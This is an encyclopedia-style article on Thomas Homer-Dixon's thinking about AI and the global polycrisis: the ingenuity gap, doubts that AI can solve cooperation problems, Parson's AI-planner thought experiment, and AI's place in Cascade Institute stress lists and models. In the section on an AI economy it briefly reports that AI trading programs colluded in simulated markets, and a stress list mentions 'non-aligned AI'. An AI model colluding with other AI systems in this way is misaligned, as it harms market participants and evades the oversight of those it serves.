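# Thomas Homer-Dixon on AI in the global polycrisis

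## Who Homer-Dixon is, and why he doubts AI will solve social problems

Thomas Homer-Dixon (born 1956) is a Canadian political scientist who studies whether and how societies cope with several large problems at once. He founded and directs the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Victoria, British Columbia. The institute mainly studies the global polycrisis, in which crises in several global systems become causally entangled and cause major human harm. It treats artificial intelligence (AI) as one of many forces involved. Homer-Dixon has said little publicly about AI, and colleagues, above all Christopher Collins, wrote most of the institute's papers on it. His own comments are mostly sceptical and draw on ideas he began developing in the late 1980s.

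### From the arms race to the Cascade Institute

Homer-Dixon grew up in the country outside Victoria, the son of a forester and an artist, and worked on oil rigs and in forestry before he settled at university. The nuclear arms race perplexed him, and he studied it at Carleton University in Ottawa and then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he finished a doctorate on the causes of conflict between groups in 1989. He then combined this interest with an older one in the natural world. In the Canada School of Public Service's video interview *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), he recalls that his first diagrams of how environmental damage might lead to violence were "a mass of spaghetti".

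After two years' work, Homer-Dixon turned the diagrams into "On the Threshold", a 1991 article in the journal *International Security*. He argued that scarcity usually leads to violence indirectly, whereas most people at the time assumed that any fighting it caused would be over the scarce resource itself, such as a well or a stretch of river. Scarcity makes people poorer, drives them to migrate, cuts the government's tax revenue and strengthens whoever already controls the land or water, and these effects combine with other causes to produce violence.

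The article reached US Vice President Al Gore, whom Homer-Dixon briefed twice. A 1994 *Atlantic* cover story by the journalist Robert Kaplan made Homer-Dixon widely known. By then he was at the University of Toronto, where he built up the peace and conflict programme. He moved to the University of Waterloo in 2008 and to the new Cascade Institute in 2020. His books include *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), *The Upside of Down* (2006), on breakdown and renewal, and *Commanding Hope* (2020).

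### The clock that walks out the door

Homer-Dixon's 1991 argument involved many causes, most of them indirect, and he found that the usual tools of political science could not handle it. He turned to the study of complex systems. A complex system is one whose overall behaviour nobody can predict from its individual parts, and he explains the idea with a mantelpiece clock. A wind-up clock is merely complicated. A repairer can take it apart, learn what each spring and cogwheel does, put it back together and trace any fault to a bent or missing piece. But if the clock grew legs and a mouth as the last screw went in, said goodbye and walked out the door, nothing about the springs and cogwheels would have led the repairer to expect it. Complexity scientists call such properties of the whole "emergent", and they find them in brains, economies, ecosystems and the climate.

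He attributes much of this emergence to nonlinearity, a lack of proportion between cause and effect. In a nonlinear system, a small push can have a large result, and a very large push may do almost nothing. In *Crisis and resilience*, an interview with the editor Scott Douglas Jacobsen from about February 2025, he gave the examples of the collapse of the cod fishery off eastern Canada around 1990 and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. In both, pressure built up gradually and then the system flipped into a different state.

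The living clock is a loose illustration, since surprise depends on the observer and a better engineer might have predicted the legs. Nonlinearity is the firmer idea, because one can look for it in catch records or bank balance sheets. Homer-Dixon also draws a practical lesson from it for governments. He thinks much of public policy happens under what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities or even which questions to ask, as opposed to risk, where past data yield probabilities. He concludes that officials should try things out, watch what happens and stay ready to change course. This is a claim about how anyone can learn what works in a society, so it also applies to AI.

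### The ingenuity gap

Homer-Dixon uses ingenuity to explain why some societies adapt to environmental stress quite smoothly and others break down. *The Ingenuity Gap* (Homer-Dixon, 1995), the journal article that preceded the book, defined ingenuity as "ideas applied to solve practical social and technical problems". He likens these ideas to recipes, which are instructions for combining materials, machines and people to make something, whether dinner or a laptop. The ingenuity gap is the amount by which a society's need for practical solutions exceeds its ability to supply them.

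The 1995 article defines both sides of the gap. The need is the smallest amount of ingenuity that would keep people as satisfied as they are now despite a given scarcity. The supply is what the society actually delivers, which requires people both to think of solutions and to put them into practice. Oddly, the definition counts ideas without regard to quality, so a society that applies more ideas supplies more ingenuity even if the ideas work worse. Homer-Dixon called the argument heuristic and had no way of measuring either side, so one can say that a gap exists or is widening, but not yet by how much. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Giving us an earthly chance* found the concept fuzzy, though useful as a thread for a popular book, and that seems right.

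Homer-Dixon distinguishes two kinds of ingenuity. Technical ingenuity solves problems in the physical world, for example by developing drought-resistant grain. Social ingenuity solves problems of how people organize their affairs, through institutions such as courts, markets and honest governments. He holds that social ingenuity comes first, because a society without working markets, universities and funding agencies gets few new technologies.

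The book opens with a case that required both technical and social ingenuity. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, carrying 296 people, blew apart over the American Midwest. The debris wrecked all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. The opening chapter, as the bookseller Biblio reprints it, follows the next 44 minutes. Maintenance engineers on the ground had never heard of such a failure and had the crew search the flight manual, which didn't help. The captain's technical ingenuity was to discover that he could turn the plane a little by giving one wing engine more power than the other. But nobody could work the throttles and do everything else, so he gave them to an off-duty pilot who had offered to help from the passenger cabin, and redistributed the remaining jobs. This social ingenuity freed the captain to think ahead.

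A researcher, Steven Predmore, later broke the cockpit recording into single thoughts or actions and counted about 30 a minute, with peaks of 50 to 60. Crews in demanding moments of routine flight rarely exceed 15. The plane crashed on landing at Sioux City, Iowa; 111 people died and 185 survived. Homer-Dixon uses the flight as a metaphor for societies in which problems arrive faster than people can think. The metaphor somewhat overstates the crew's control. Pilots later made 35 attempts in a simulator and could not get near the runway, and the captain himself listed luck first among the reasons anyone survived.

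Homer-Dixon was arguing throughout against Julian Simon, a professor of business at the University of Maryland and author of *The Ultimate Resource*. Simon held that scarcity corrects itself. When something runs short, its price rises, which rewards whoever finds more of it or a substitute, and a larger population has more people to look. In his reading notes, *Ingenuity Optimists*, Homer-Dixon recalls that he jokingly called an early draft of his reply "the ultimate response". He grants that people are stunningly inventive, but he disputes an assumption he finds implicit in the optimists' case, that the supply of ingenuity is almost perfectly elastic, so that a society will get however much it needs at no higher price.

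Homer-Dixon lists four things that hold back the supply of ingenuity. Markets fail to price resources that nobody owns, such as ocean ecosystems, so inventors get no price signal. Scarcity provokes small, well-organised groups to defend what they have and block reforms that would help everyone else, which he calls social friction. Poor countries lack money and trained people. Science also has limits, including the rising cost of research and the finite capacity of the human mind.

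Reason's *The Eternal Return of Malthus*, a reply to a 2006 newspaper article by Homer-Dixon, describes Simon's famous bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that mineral prices would fall between 1980 and 1990. They fell by 57 percent. The result is good evidence against general pessimism, but minerals are the easy case for Simon because somebody owns the ore and sells it at a price, and a shortage of iron does not spread to the things around it. Homer-Dixon worried mainly about forests, fisheries, soils and water, where neither condition holds.

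### The argument about AI

Homer-Dixon's clearest statement on what AI cannot do came in the Canada School of Public Service interview. His host had asked about a world that makes great progress in software and still has trouble feeding people. Homer-Dixon replied that human inventiveness is lopsided: very good at laptops and phones, poor at social problems, and worst at those that need cooperation on a large scale. Perhaps AI would fix some of this, he went on, but "I'm not terribly optimistic about that", in part because developers train it on existing human knowledge, which is lopsided in the same way. Spelled out, the argument runs:

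1. The hardest problems people face are social, above all problems of large-scale cooperation.
2. Human knowledge is strong on technology and weak on cooperation.
3. AI acquires its abilities from that knowledge.
4. So AI will help least where people most need help.

Climate change is his standing example, and cooperation is clearly the main obstacle there, because every country benefits from the others' cuts in emissions whether or not it makes its own. But a technical advance can shrink a social problem. If clean power cost less than coal everywhere, a country would gain by switching whatever its neighbours did, and a climate treaty would matter less. So even an AI that was good only at technology could reduce the need for diplomacy. Going by his 1995 article, Homer-Dixon would probably answer that societies need good institutions before they get the technology, and that imported technology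 often suits poor countries badly. That is a fair point about inventing technology but a weaker one about buying it, since a country with a weak research system can still import cheap solar panels.

Striking evidence supports the view that social knowledge is weak. *Worrying Efficiently*, Barbara Boyle Torrey's 2001 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a task force that the Central Intelligence Agency set up, at Gore's request, to predict which states would collapse. Teams of researchers spent thousands of hours on the data and found three warning signs: little foreign trade, high infant mortality and a low level of democracy. Applied to 161 countries, these signs identified two of three real failures and raised 50 false alarms, so about one alarm in 26 was genuine. This is partly because state failure is rare, and any imperfect test for a rare event produces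 mostly false alarms. Still, a policymaker could do little with such a forecast. Researchers do know something about cooperation, and Homer-Dixon himself credits the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without ruining them. But much of this knowledge concerns villages and fisheries, and it may not apply to a resource as large as the atmosphere.

Recent events have most weakened the step from "AI learned from human knowledge" to "AI has the limits of human knowledge". In October 2026 Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm one of its internal Claude models had found with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method must,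 in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with n. The new algorithm contradicts this because its running time is 2^o(n), meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in the same month, with a proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The Claude model's result was absent from its training data and contradicted a working assumption of many researchers in the field, so AI is not limited simply to the answers people already had.

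A narrower version of the premise is still defensible. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and get a reliable verdict on each, but nobody can check a constitution that way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most problems of cooperation are open-ended, for reasons found in Homer-Dixon's own work on complex systems. Effects arrive years late and out of proportion to their causes, and no one can rerun a country's history with a different policy. This is a better reason for his pessimism than the balance of the training data, and it leads to a different prediction. More and better social science would solve the problem if lopsided data were the cause. But if the cause is the lack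 of a reliable test, AI should improve first at social tasks where results come back quickly, such as drafting a compromise text that the parties can accept or reject the same afternoon, and remain weak at designing institutions meant to last fifty years.

Homer-Dixon's own book raises a further difficulty. In the chapter that Biblio reprints, he writes that "there is usually no shortage of good ideas". He argues that the critical obstacles tend to come when people try to carry ideas out, and that the biggest is often competition among powerful groups, which stalls reform. If so, what AI learned from matters less than the 2026 remark suggests. An AI with a perfect education in social science would add more good proposals when there are already enough. It might help a reformer carry them out by finding allies or answering objections, but it would help the reformer's opponents in the same way.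 In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A*, from around the time the book came out, Homer-Dixon complained that special interests were using mass faxes and computer-dialled voicemail to swamp political leaders. Language models make that sort of campaign even easier. Kapoor and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect human and organisational change, more than AI capability, to set the pace of AI's effects.

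AI plausibly does raise the supply of ingenuity where trained people are scarce. In 1980 sub-Saharan Africa had about 45 research scientists and engineers per million people, compared with 2,900 in the developed countries. The 1995 article uses the economist Paul Romer's distinction between designs and skills. Once someone has made a design, it is available to everyone at once, whereas a skill such as the ability to add belongs to one person, who can be in only one place at a time. A trained AI model is more like a design than a skill, because its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. That could make a large difference to a country with few agronomists, and neither the article nor the 2026 remark accounts for this.

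The conclusion that AI will help least where people most need help is therefore about relative amounts, and it could be true even if AI did a good deal of social good. The gap is the difference between the ingenuity a society needs and the ingenuity it supplies. If AI raises the need more than the supply, the gap widens even though AI has been helpful. The notes to a two-part interview with Homer-Dixon on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*, which took place after *Commanding Hope* appeared in 2020, assert such a rise in need, saying that technology such as AI "causes the complexity of our world to explode". This is the programme's wording rather than his, but it fits his framework well.

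In his interview with Jacobsen, Homer-Dixon gave his own account of how AI adds to the need. He was concerned about "epistemic fragmentation", in which people retreat into separate bubbles of knowledge and stop agreeing on what is real. He said AI speeds this up because anyone can now manufacture evidence for a false story, and he expected it to worsen polarisation. He gave no data for this forecast, and he also said that nobody knows much about where the technology is going. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that he said cut estimates of AI's energy use by 90 percent overnight. He thought the same uncertainty left room for good outcomes that nobody can yet see, "even from AI".

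### Could an AI run the economy?

In October 2020 the Cascade Institute issued *Max*, a paper by Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sits on the institute's scientific advisory board. Parson (2020) tests Homer-Dixon's doubts against perhaps the largest cooperation problem by asking whether an AI named Max could run an economy better than markets do.

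The question is a century old. After the Russian revolution, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that central planners must fail because the information they need exists only in the prices that trading produces. Oskar Lange answered that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising and lowering them until supply met demand. Friedrich Hayek replied that even if this worked in theory, the data were too numerous, too local and too quick to change for any office to handle. Lange's final reply, published in 1967 after his death, was that computers had made the job easy. Parson assumes that Max has as much computing power as needed, then examines the problems that remain.

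If Max sets quantities by telling each firm what to make, it runs into the problem that wrecked Soviet-style planning, which is that the people who carry out the orders have their own interests and know things the planner does not. Parson concludes that no advance in computing removes this problem. Having Max set all the prices, as Lange proposed, might avoid it. Parson thinks the most promising design leaves markets running and has Max adjust the prices they produce. Suppose a tonne of coal sells for $100 and does $60 of damage to people other than the buyer and seller. Max adds a $60 tax, so the buyer faces the full cost. Where an activity benefits outsiders, Max adds a subsidy. Economists call these Pigovian taxes and subsidies, after Arthur Pigou, and Max would apply them to everything at once. Parson acknowledges that Max would still need enormous amounts of data. Somebody would also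 have to tell it what counts as social welfare.

Defenders of markets think this concedes too little. Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* objects to Parson's proposal on the grounds that property, prices and profit generate the information a planner would use. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint, argues that people who think modern AI has solved Hayek's problem misunderstand what kind of knowledge these models have. An essay on a University at Buffalo site raises the objection closest to Homer-Dixon's thinking. It argues that an economy with an AI planner would also be full of other AIs buying, selling and gathering data, and the planner would have to track what they all did, so the economy would become more complex as the planner's computing power grew. The essay adds that AI trading programs have colluded in simulated stock markets.

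Parson's thought experiment counts against Homer-Dixon on the narrow question of AI's ability. Max, the AI it describes, would be useful on the problem Homer-Dixon calls intractable, since one of Parson's examples is correcting the price of fossil fuels. But Pigou published the method for that correction in 1920, and a government that wants a carbon tax can work out a tolerable one without Max. Where such taxes are missing, it is usually because voters dislike them and the industries that would pay them lobby hard. Those voters and industries would have the same reasons to keep Max switched off.

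## What a global polycrisis is, and where AI enters it

The ingenuity gap is the difference between how many solutions a society needs and how many it can supply. Homer-Dixon's next book on the subject, *The Upside of Down* (2006), is about what happens when the solutions don't arrive and several problems become crises at the same time. The concept of a global polycrisis grew out of that book. AI was not among the main causes of breakdown in the book, and the Cascade Institute added it to the list much later.

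### Tectonic stresses and synchronous failure

Homer-Dixon compares social breakdown to an earthquake, in which pressure builds unseen for years and then releases suddenly. He names five "tectonic stresses": unequal population growth in rich and poor societies; the growing scarcity of conventional oil; damage to land, water, forests and fisheries; climate change; and an unstable world economy with widening income gaps. He thinks energy matters most because a society needs it for everything else, including growing food.

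Technology contributes through two "multipliers", which make the stresses more destructive. Homer-Dixon described them in *Synchronous Failure*, a speech he gave while planning the book. One is the rising speed and connectedness of human activity, which lets damage in one part of a network spread to the rest, as in the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. The other is the growing power of small groups to destroy things and people. His example was the two people with one rifle who had recently terrorised Washington for weeks.

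Synchronous failure is Homer-Dixon's name for several systems failing together because their stresses interact. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the financial crisis and oil shock of 2008. Easy credit had fed economic growth, which raised the demand for oil, and cheap petrol had made it practical to build American suburbs a long drive from work. By 2008 the oil market had no slack left. The price of a barrel rose from $90 in January to nearly $150 in June, and petrol passed $4 a gallon. Many suburban homeowners with shaky finances could no longer afford their mortgages, defaults soared, and the securities that banks had built on those mortgages lost their value. Banks could not tell which other banks were solvent, so they stopped doing business with each other.

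The authors acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis. Subprime lenders had begun to fail in 2007, before petrol reached that price, so expensive oil probably deepened the crisis rather than starting it. The main point, that the two events are causally linked, would still hold.

The hopeful part of the 2006 book is catagenesis, or renewal through breakdown. Homer-Dixon draws on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who held that forests and other complex systems grow, become rigid, collapse and grow again. In a published extract, Homer-Dixon argues that societies should aim for "graceful" failure, in which the damage stays limited and undamaged parts help the damaged part recover. For example, after the earthquake and fire of 1906, San Francisco received so much gold from outside that it ran out of vault space. But he does not think renewal is automatic. In a 2006 talk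 summarised in the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, he pointed out that the Great Depression led to Roosevelt's reforms in the United States and to Hitler in Germany.

Synchronous failure makes catagenesis much harder. San Francisco recovered because the rest of the United States, and the insurers in London and Germany, were intact. If every region is in trouble at once, none can send money to the others. Homer-Dixon and colleagues made the same point in 2015, writing that second chances were becoming rarer. Richard Matthew, who reviewed the book for the ECSP Report (2008), admired it but found its closing advice less detailed than its diagnosis.

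### The definition of a polycrisis

The theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and it became fashionable at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) tried to give it a precise meaning in *Global polycrisis*, where they define a global polycrisis as a set of crises, in more than one global system, whose causes and effects are so tangled together that they "significantly degrade humanity's prospects". The Cascade Institute now refers to "major human harm" instead on its *Polycrisis* page.

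A crisis is a sudden event or series of events that significantly harms a large number of people in a fairly short time. By this definition, the Cuban Missile Crisis was only an acute risk of a crisis, because the harm has to actually happen.

The concept keeps the slow stresses, the sudden release and the emphasis on connectedness from the 2006 book. The biggest change is that Lawrence and colleagues argue a polycrisis is already under way, whereas synchronous failure was mainly a warning about the future. They include the after-effects of the pandemic, inflation combined with low growth, volatile food and energy markets, conflict between major powers, political unrest and extreme weather. Most of the stresses in the 2006 book came from humanity's relationship with nature, but the newer work gives more room to politics, ideology and technology. The definition leaves out renewal, although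 Lawrence and colleagues still hope that a small, well-chosen action could tip a system into a better state.

### How a crisis starts and spreads

Lawrence and colleagues begin with a single system, which they picture as a ball in a basin. Small knocks move the ball, but the sides of the basin return it to the bottom. A stress is a slow process, lasting years or decades, that makes the basin shallower. A trigger is a sudden event that knocks the ball over the rim. The system is in crisis while the ball is outside any basin, and the crisis ends when the ball rolls back into its old basin or settles in a new one.

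In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses were a growing trade in securities that few people understood and big banks' increasing dependence on one another. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. Central banks ended the crisis by rescuing commercial banks and sharply cutting interest rates, and the world economy settled into a new basin of weak demand and low growth.

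In this model, a crisis requires both stress and a trigger, so the same trigger does little harm to a system in a deep basin. The model also distinguishes crisis from harm in general. Slavery caused immense suffering for centuries, but it does not count as a crisis under this model because it was stable.

A crisis in one system can be connected with trouble in another in several ways, and the authors took the main three from research on how ecosystems collapse:

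- Two systems may share a stress. An ageing population strains hospitals and also shrinks the workforce.
- One crisis may set off or worsen another, like a falling domino. Governments spent heavily to get through the pandemic, and this spending helped to trigger inflation.
- Two crises may feed each other. A pandemic overwhelms hospitals, and overwhelmed hospitals make the pandemic worse.

The authors add that systems may share a trigger. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed set off crises in both energy and food.

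Their longest example of feedback concerns nationalism, and it runs as follows:

1. Economic turmoil creates grievances that help populist leaders take power.
2. These leaders blame foreigners and minorities and loosen ties with the world economy. This makes the turmoil worse, which gives them more grievances to exploit.
3. They also withdraw from international institutions, so countries do less together to slow climate change.
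4. Extreme weather drives migrants towards richer countries, where their arrival increases support for nationalists.
5. Hostility to migrants turns violent, and war over scarce resources produces more refugees and more economic turmoil.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Lawrence and colleagues think the loop between the first two has operated in the last decade in countries including Venezuela, Turkey and Sri Lanka. The later steps are about the decades ahead, and Lawrence and colleagues say that none of this is inevitable. Long chains are also less likely than they sound. If each of five steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 17 percent chance. But the loop between the first two steps could do a lot of damage even if the later steps never happened.

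The crises in a polycrisis are causally linked, which distinguishes it from a run of bad luck. Political leaders often speak of a "perfect storm", which implies that the crises happen to coincide. An earthquake in Chile and a bank failure in Japan in the same week would not be a polycrisis if neither affected the other. In a polycrisis, the combined harm differs from the harm the crises would have done separately, and is usually greater, so governments cannot deal with them one at a time.

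A systemic risk is the possibility that trouble in one part of a system will spread and disrupt the whole, whereas a polycrisis is harm already happening across several systems. The authors accept that two systems would technically be enough, but they think the concept is useful only for three or more, because the number of possible interactions then grows very quickly. A polycrisis also needs more than one crisis, so an asteroid that wiped out humanity would not count. By the same reasoning, neither would an AI that did so in a single event. The framework is better suited to describing AI as something that weakens or connects other systems than as a lone catastrophe.

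### AI on the lists of stresses

Homer-Dixon and his co-authors give AI a modest role in their 2024 paper. They list five global systems that are changing radically at the same time: the Earth's environment, energy, international security, the economy and information. AI is driving the change in information, and they call its effects on jobs, decision making and security unclear but probably unprecedented. They suspect that common stresses help to explain why all five systems are changing at once.

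AI is the last entry in the Cascade Institute's preliminary list, *Twelve global systemic stresses*, which also includes climate heating, ageing populations and rivalry between great powers. The entry is called "Propagation of large language model artificial intelligence". The institute expects AI to displace white-collar and blue-collar workers and to intensify cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance. It also mentions "non-aligned AI", meaning AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and "normal accidents" in automated systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accidents" to mean accidents caused by interactions between tightly linked parts, even when no single fault would have caused much harm.

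Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, extended the list to 14 for the Global Risk Institute, which does research for the financial sector. Homer-Dixon was not an author. AI is again last, now as "Propagation of artificial intelligence", and the authors place its origin in the world's infrastructure. They think it affects six of their nine global systems:

| System | What AI is said to do |
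|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Makes automated services such as power and healthcare more vulnerable, and increases cyber threats |
| Economy | Displaces workers and widens inequality |
| World order | Drives an arms race and gives small groups more power to cause disruption |
| Social order and governance | Spreads misinformation and helps governments watch their citizens |
| Energy | Raises demand, with data centres likely to need 160 percent more energy by 2030 |
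| Food | Competes with farms for water, which data centres use for cooling |

Only climate heating, changes in energy supply and ideological polarisation affect as many systems as AI does. The authors warn that this count measures how widely a stress reaches, not how severe it is. They chose the 14 stresses by surveying other organisations' risk reports and keeping the problems that fitted their definition, so AI's place on the list partly reflects how much other people worry about it.

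It is doubtful whether AI fits the definition of a stress. The argument for building risk analysis around stresses is that they change slowly enough to track and model, whereas triggers are hard to predict. But forecasts of AI, unlike those of ageing or sea-level rise, have shifted by decades in a short time. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins cite a 2023 survey in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. Some forecasters have since come to expect such AI within a few years.

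AI may fit better among the multipliers of 2006, because it makes human activity faster and more connected and gives small groups more power to do harm. The 2025 report covers both effects, listing "hyper-connection" and "dispersion of power" among a handful of general conditions that can weaken any complex system. If AI is mainly a multiplier, counting the systems it touches understates its importance, since it would also make the other 13 stresses worse.

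### Soros's claim that AI is the main source

The financier George Soros (2023), in *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, ranked AI much higher, as the main source of the polycrisis, ahead of climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This was mainly because he thought AI was especially good at producing instruments of control, which help "closed" societies watch their subjects and so threaten "open" ones. He thought rules for AI would have to be global, because anyone who evaded them would gain an advantage, but that open and closed societies were too deeply divided to agree on any. He also expected AI disinformation to play a dangerous role in the 2024 American election.

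Soros's claim was wrong as a description of 2023, because the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the surge in inflation had all begun before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It makes more sense as a forecast, but of something the polycrisis concept doesn't cover well. A government that used AI to suppress all opposition might be very stable. Lawrence and colleagues would not call it a crisis because, like slavery, it would be a lasting harm.

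Homer-Dixon gave a different answer four months later in *Why so much is going wrong at the same time*, an article for Vox. He wrote that the Earth's energy imbalance seemed to be emerging as the most powerful single driver of crises. Greenhouse gases cause this imbalance, in which the planet receives more energy from the sun than it sends back into space. Homer-Dixon had the better case in 2023, because extreme weather was already doing great damage. But neither he nor Soros offered a way to compare the two causes, and the institute's lists do not provide one.

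### Objections and replies

Critics have often dismissed "polycrisis" as a buzzword. A January 2023 Vox article by the political scientist Daniel Drezner had "buzzword of the moment" in its headline. Lawrence and colleagues largely accept this criticism of past usage. They call the word underspecified and offer their definition as the remedy. The definition has had some success, since a later review, *Understanding polycrisis*, quotes it as a detailed one, but the review still notes that the concept is ambiguous. Lawrence and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold of harm for later researchers to settle, so the concept is clear enough to guide research, but nobody can yet say exactly when a polycrisis begins or ends. They also write that today's crises are certainly interconnected, "although exactly how remains unclear".

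Others object that troubles have always coincided. The historian Niall Ferguson called the polycrisis "just history happening". Homer-Dixon devotes most of his Vox article to this objection and replies with four measures of change:

- Humanity uses six times as much energy as in 1950.
- The Earth's energy imbalance is equivalent to exploding 600,000 Hiroshima bombs a day.
- The population has grown from 2 billion to 8 billion in about a century.
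- People and goods move around far more. The number of air passengers nearly tripled between 1980 and 2020, and the value of world trade rose twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, though part of that rise is inflation.

He illustrates the combined effect of these changes by saying that humanity has become more like a field of genetically identical corn. A blight spreads easily through such a field because the plants stand close together, and it harms them all equally because they are alike. Cholera took years to go round the world in the 19th century and influenza took months in 1918, but a new pathogen now takes only weeks.

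This reply shows that conditions have changed so that a shock can travel faster than before, but it doesn't show that crises now become entangled more often. In 2015 Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggested investigating this by listing the crises of the last century and looking for trends in their number, type and severity. The 2024 paper relies on examples instead. It also counts the oil shocks of the 1970s and the crash of 2008–09 as earlier polycrises, which concedes part of Ferguson's point.

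Drezner also charged that arguments about polycrisis are neo-Malthusian, meaning that they blame too much on population growth and resource depletion. Lawrence and colleagues reply that this misrepresents them, and the charge is unfair to their paper, which gives ideology and politics a large role. It is fairer to Homer-Dixon's own writing, since population and energy use are two of his four measures, although he says that population growth is no cause for alarm by itself.

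The critics' best evidence is oil. In his 2006 talk, Homer-Dixon said that American oil production appeared to have peaked and to be entering terminal decline. High prices then helped make shale drilling profitable, and the United States now produces more oil than ever. Julian Simon thought scarcity would correct itself in this way. Homer-Dixon's point about resources that nobody owns is still a sound answer for climate change and the loss of species, but he had singled out oil as the central stress.

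Critics on the left argue that the concept distracts attention from capitalism, which they see as the root cause. Homer-Dixon and his colleagues do address capitalism. Lawrence and colleagues blame "neoliberal arrangements", by which they mean open markets with few social or environmental safeguards, for making the world economy more uniform and too tightly connected. According to Matthew's review in the ECSP Report, *The Upside of Down* also treats the capitalist drive for growth as a cause of breakdown. Ending capitalism would not remove every stress, since planned economies have also polluted heavily and a virus can spread under any system of ownership.

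The objection still has force against the lists, which present inequality, financial fragility, industrial farming and ecological damage as separate items, so a reader could easily miss a cause that they share. The 2025 report says that AI concentrates wealth and power, but it likewise describes the spread of AI as a separate process, when much of that spread comes from companies competing for profit and states competing for military advantage.

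A further objection is that crises prompt solutions and sometimes ease other crises. Homer-Dixon and colleagues raised a version of it in 2015. They replied that societies often waste the opportunity a crisis gives them or produce the wrong kind of innovation, and they described the future as an uncertain race between harder problems and better solutions. This does not answer the point that one crisis can ease another, and their own example shows how much that can matter. When the financial crisis cut demand in 2008, the price of oil fell by nearly $100 a barrel in three months, which ended the oil price crisis at least for a while.

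The 2024 paper acknowledges in one sentence that a crisis can sometimes dampen another, but all the feedback loops it works through are harmful. Its authors criticise the World Economic Forum's risk maps for leaving out cases where one risk makes another less likely, and their own feedback diagrams need the same correction. A map that omits these cases will tend to make the world look more dangerous with every arrow added.

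## How the Polycrisis Core Model treats information technology

The Polycrisis Core Model (PCM) is a computer model of 11 linked global systems, including information technology, and of the states they might be in around 2040. Homer-Dixon is using it to try to find evidence for a future that people could work towards. He thinks people cannot do without hope, and that diagrams in which every crisis worsens the others leave little room for it. He wrote *Commanding Hope* (2020) partly for his two children, to describe such a future without lying to them about the present.

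### Honest hope

Homer-Dixon explained his idea of hope to the emergency planner Shaun Koopman in the interview *Exploring the dimensions of hope in a world of peril*. Honest hope starts from the best scientific account of how bad things are. Powerful hope has a definite goal, which gives people a reason to act. Astute hope includes a strategy for reaching the goal and dealing with opponents. None of this requires confidence. When young people ask him about the chance of getting through the next century or so reasonably intact, he might say 20 percent, and he finds they can work with that.

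Almost anything is possible, however, so honest hope needs some way to tell a real possibility from a wish. In the interview, Homer-Dixon gives the example of South Africa, where everyone he met in 1983 expected apartheid to end in a bloodbath, but it ended in a negotiated transition. The example shows that experts and citizens can be too gloomy, but not which of today's hopes are realistic.

Homer-Dixon holds that societies are hard to change because worldviews, institutions and technologies keep one another in place. The Cascade Institute's *Institute Origins* gives the example of the private car, which, like free markets, both supports and is supported by a belief in personal freedom. In a review of *Commanding Hope*, Alexander (2022) took this to mean that a society must change all three together, and doubted that everyone would unite around the values the book proposes.

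A new technology is therefore not enough by itself, and *Commanding Hope* has a chapter called "The False Promise of Techno-Optimism". *Hope has seen better days*, an essay adapted from the book, mentions AI only in passing, as one of several advances that seem about to improve at least some people's lives. In a later newspaper article, *Plenty of reason for hope, if we work together for change*, Homer-Dixon gave AI-guided robots as an example of a technological stress, because they tend to shift wealth from workers to owners of capital.

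### How the model works

Earlier world models, such as the one behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), used equations that need measured quantities. In *Polycrisis Core Model, v3.0*, a set of slides from April 2026, Homer-Dixon argues that this biases the models towards physical processes, because most expert knowledge of politics and society is much vaguer. An expert might be highly confident that state failure would break up international cooperation but unable to write an equation for it. The Polycrisis Core Model instead uses cross-impact balance analysis, which the German scholar Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed in the early 2000s to combine such judgments.

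The 11 systems, which the team calls descriptors, are the economy, types of government, world order, inequality, conflict, energy, climate, health, food, transport and information technology. Each has three to five possible states, 45 in all. Health, for instance, can have a low, medium or high burden of disease. Choosing one state for each descriptor produces a scenario, and there are 4.05 million possible scenarios.

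The team then made 1,832 judgments of how each state would affect every state of the other ten descriptors. They scored each effect from −3 (confident that it would inhibit the other state) to +3 (confident that it would promote it). For example, they scored the effect of "nonocracy", the absence of a working central government, on a fragmented world order as +3. A state's scores across the states of any one descriptor must add up to zero, so if the team scored one outcome as more likely, they had to score at least one other as less likely.

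The April slides illustrate the calculation with an invented matrix of three descriptors. Each row below gives the effect of one state on the states in the columns. The table omits the two rows that the example never uses.

| Cause | 1A | 1B | 2A | 2B | 3A | 3B | 3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | | | 3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1B | | | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2A | 1 | −1 | | | 2 | −1 | −1 |
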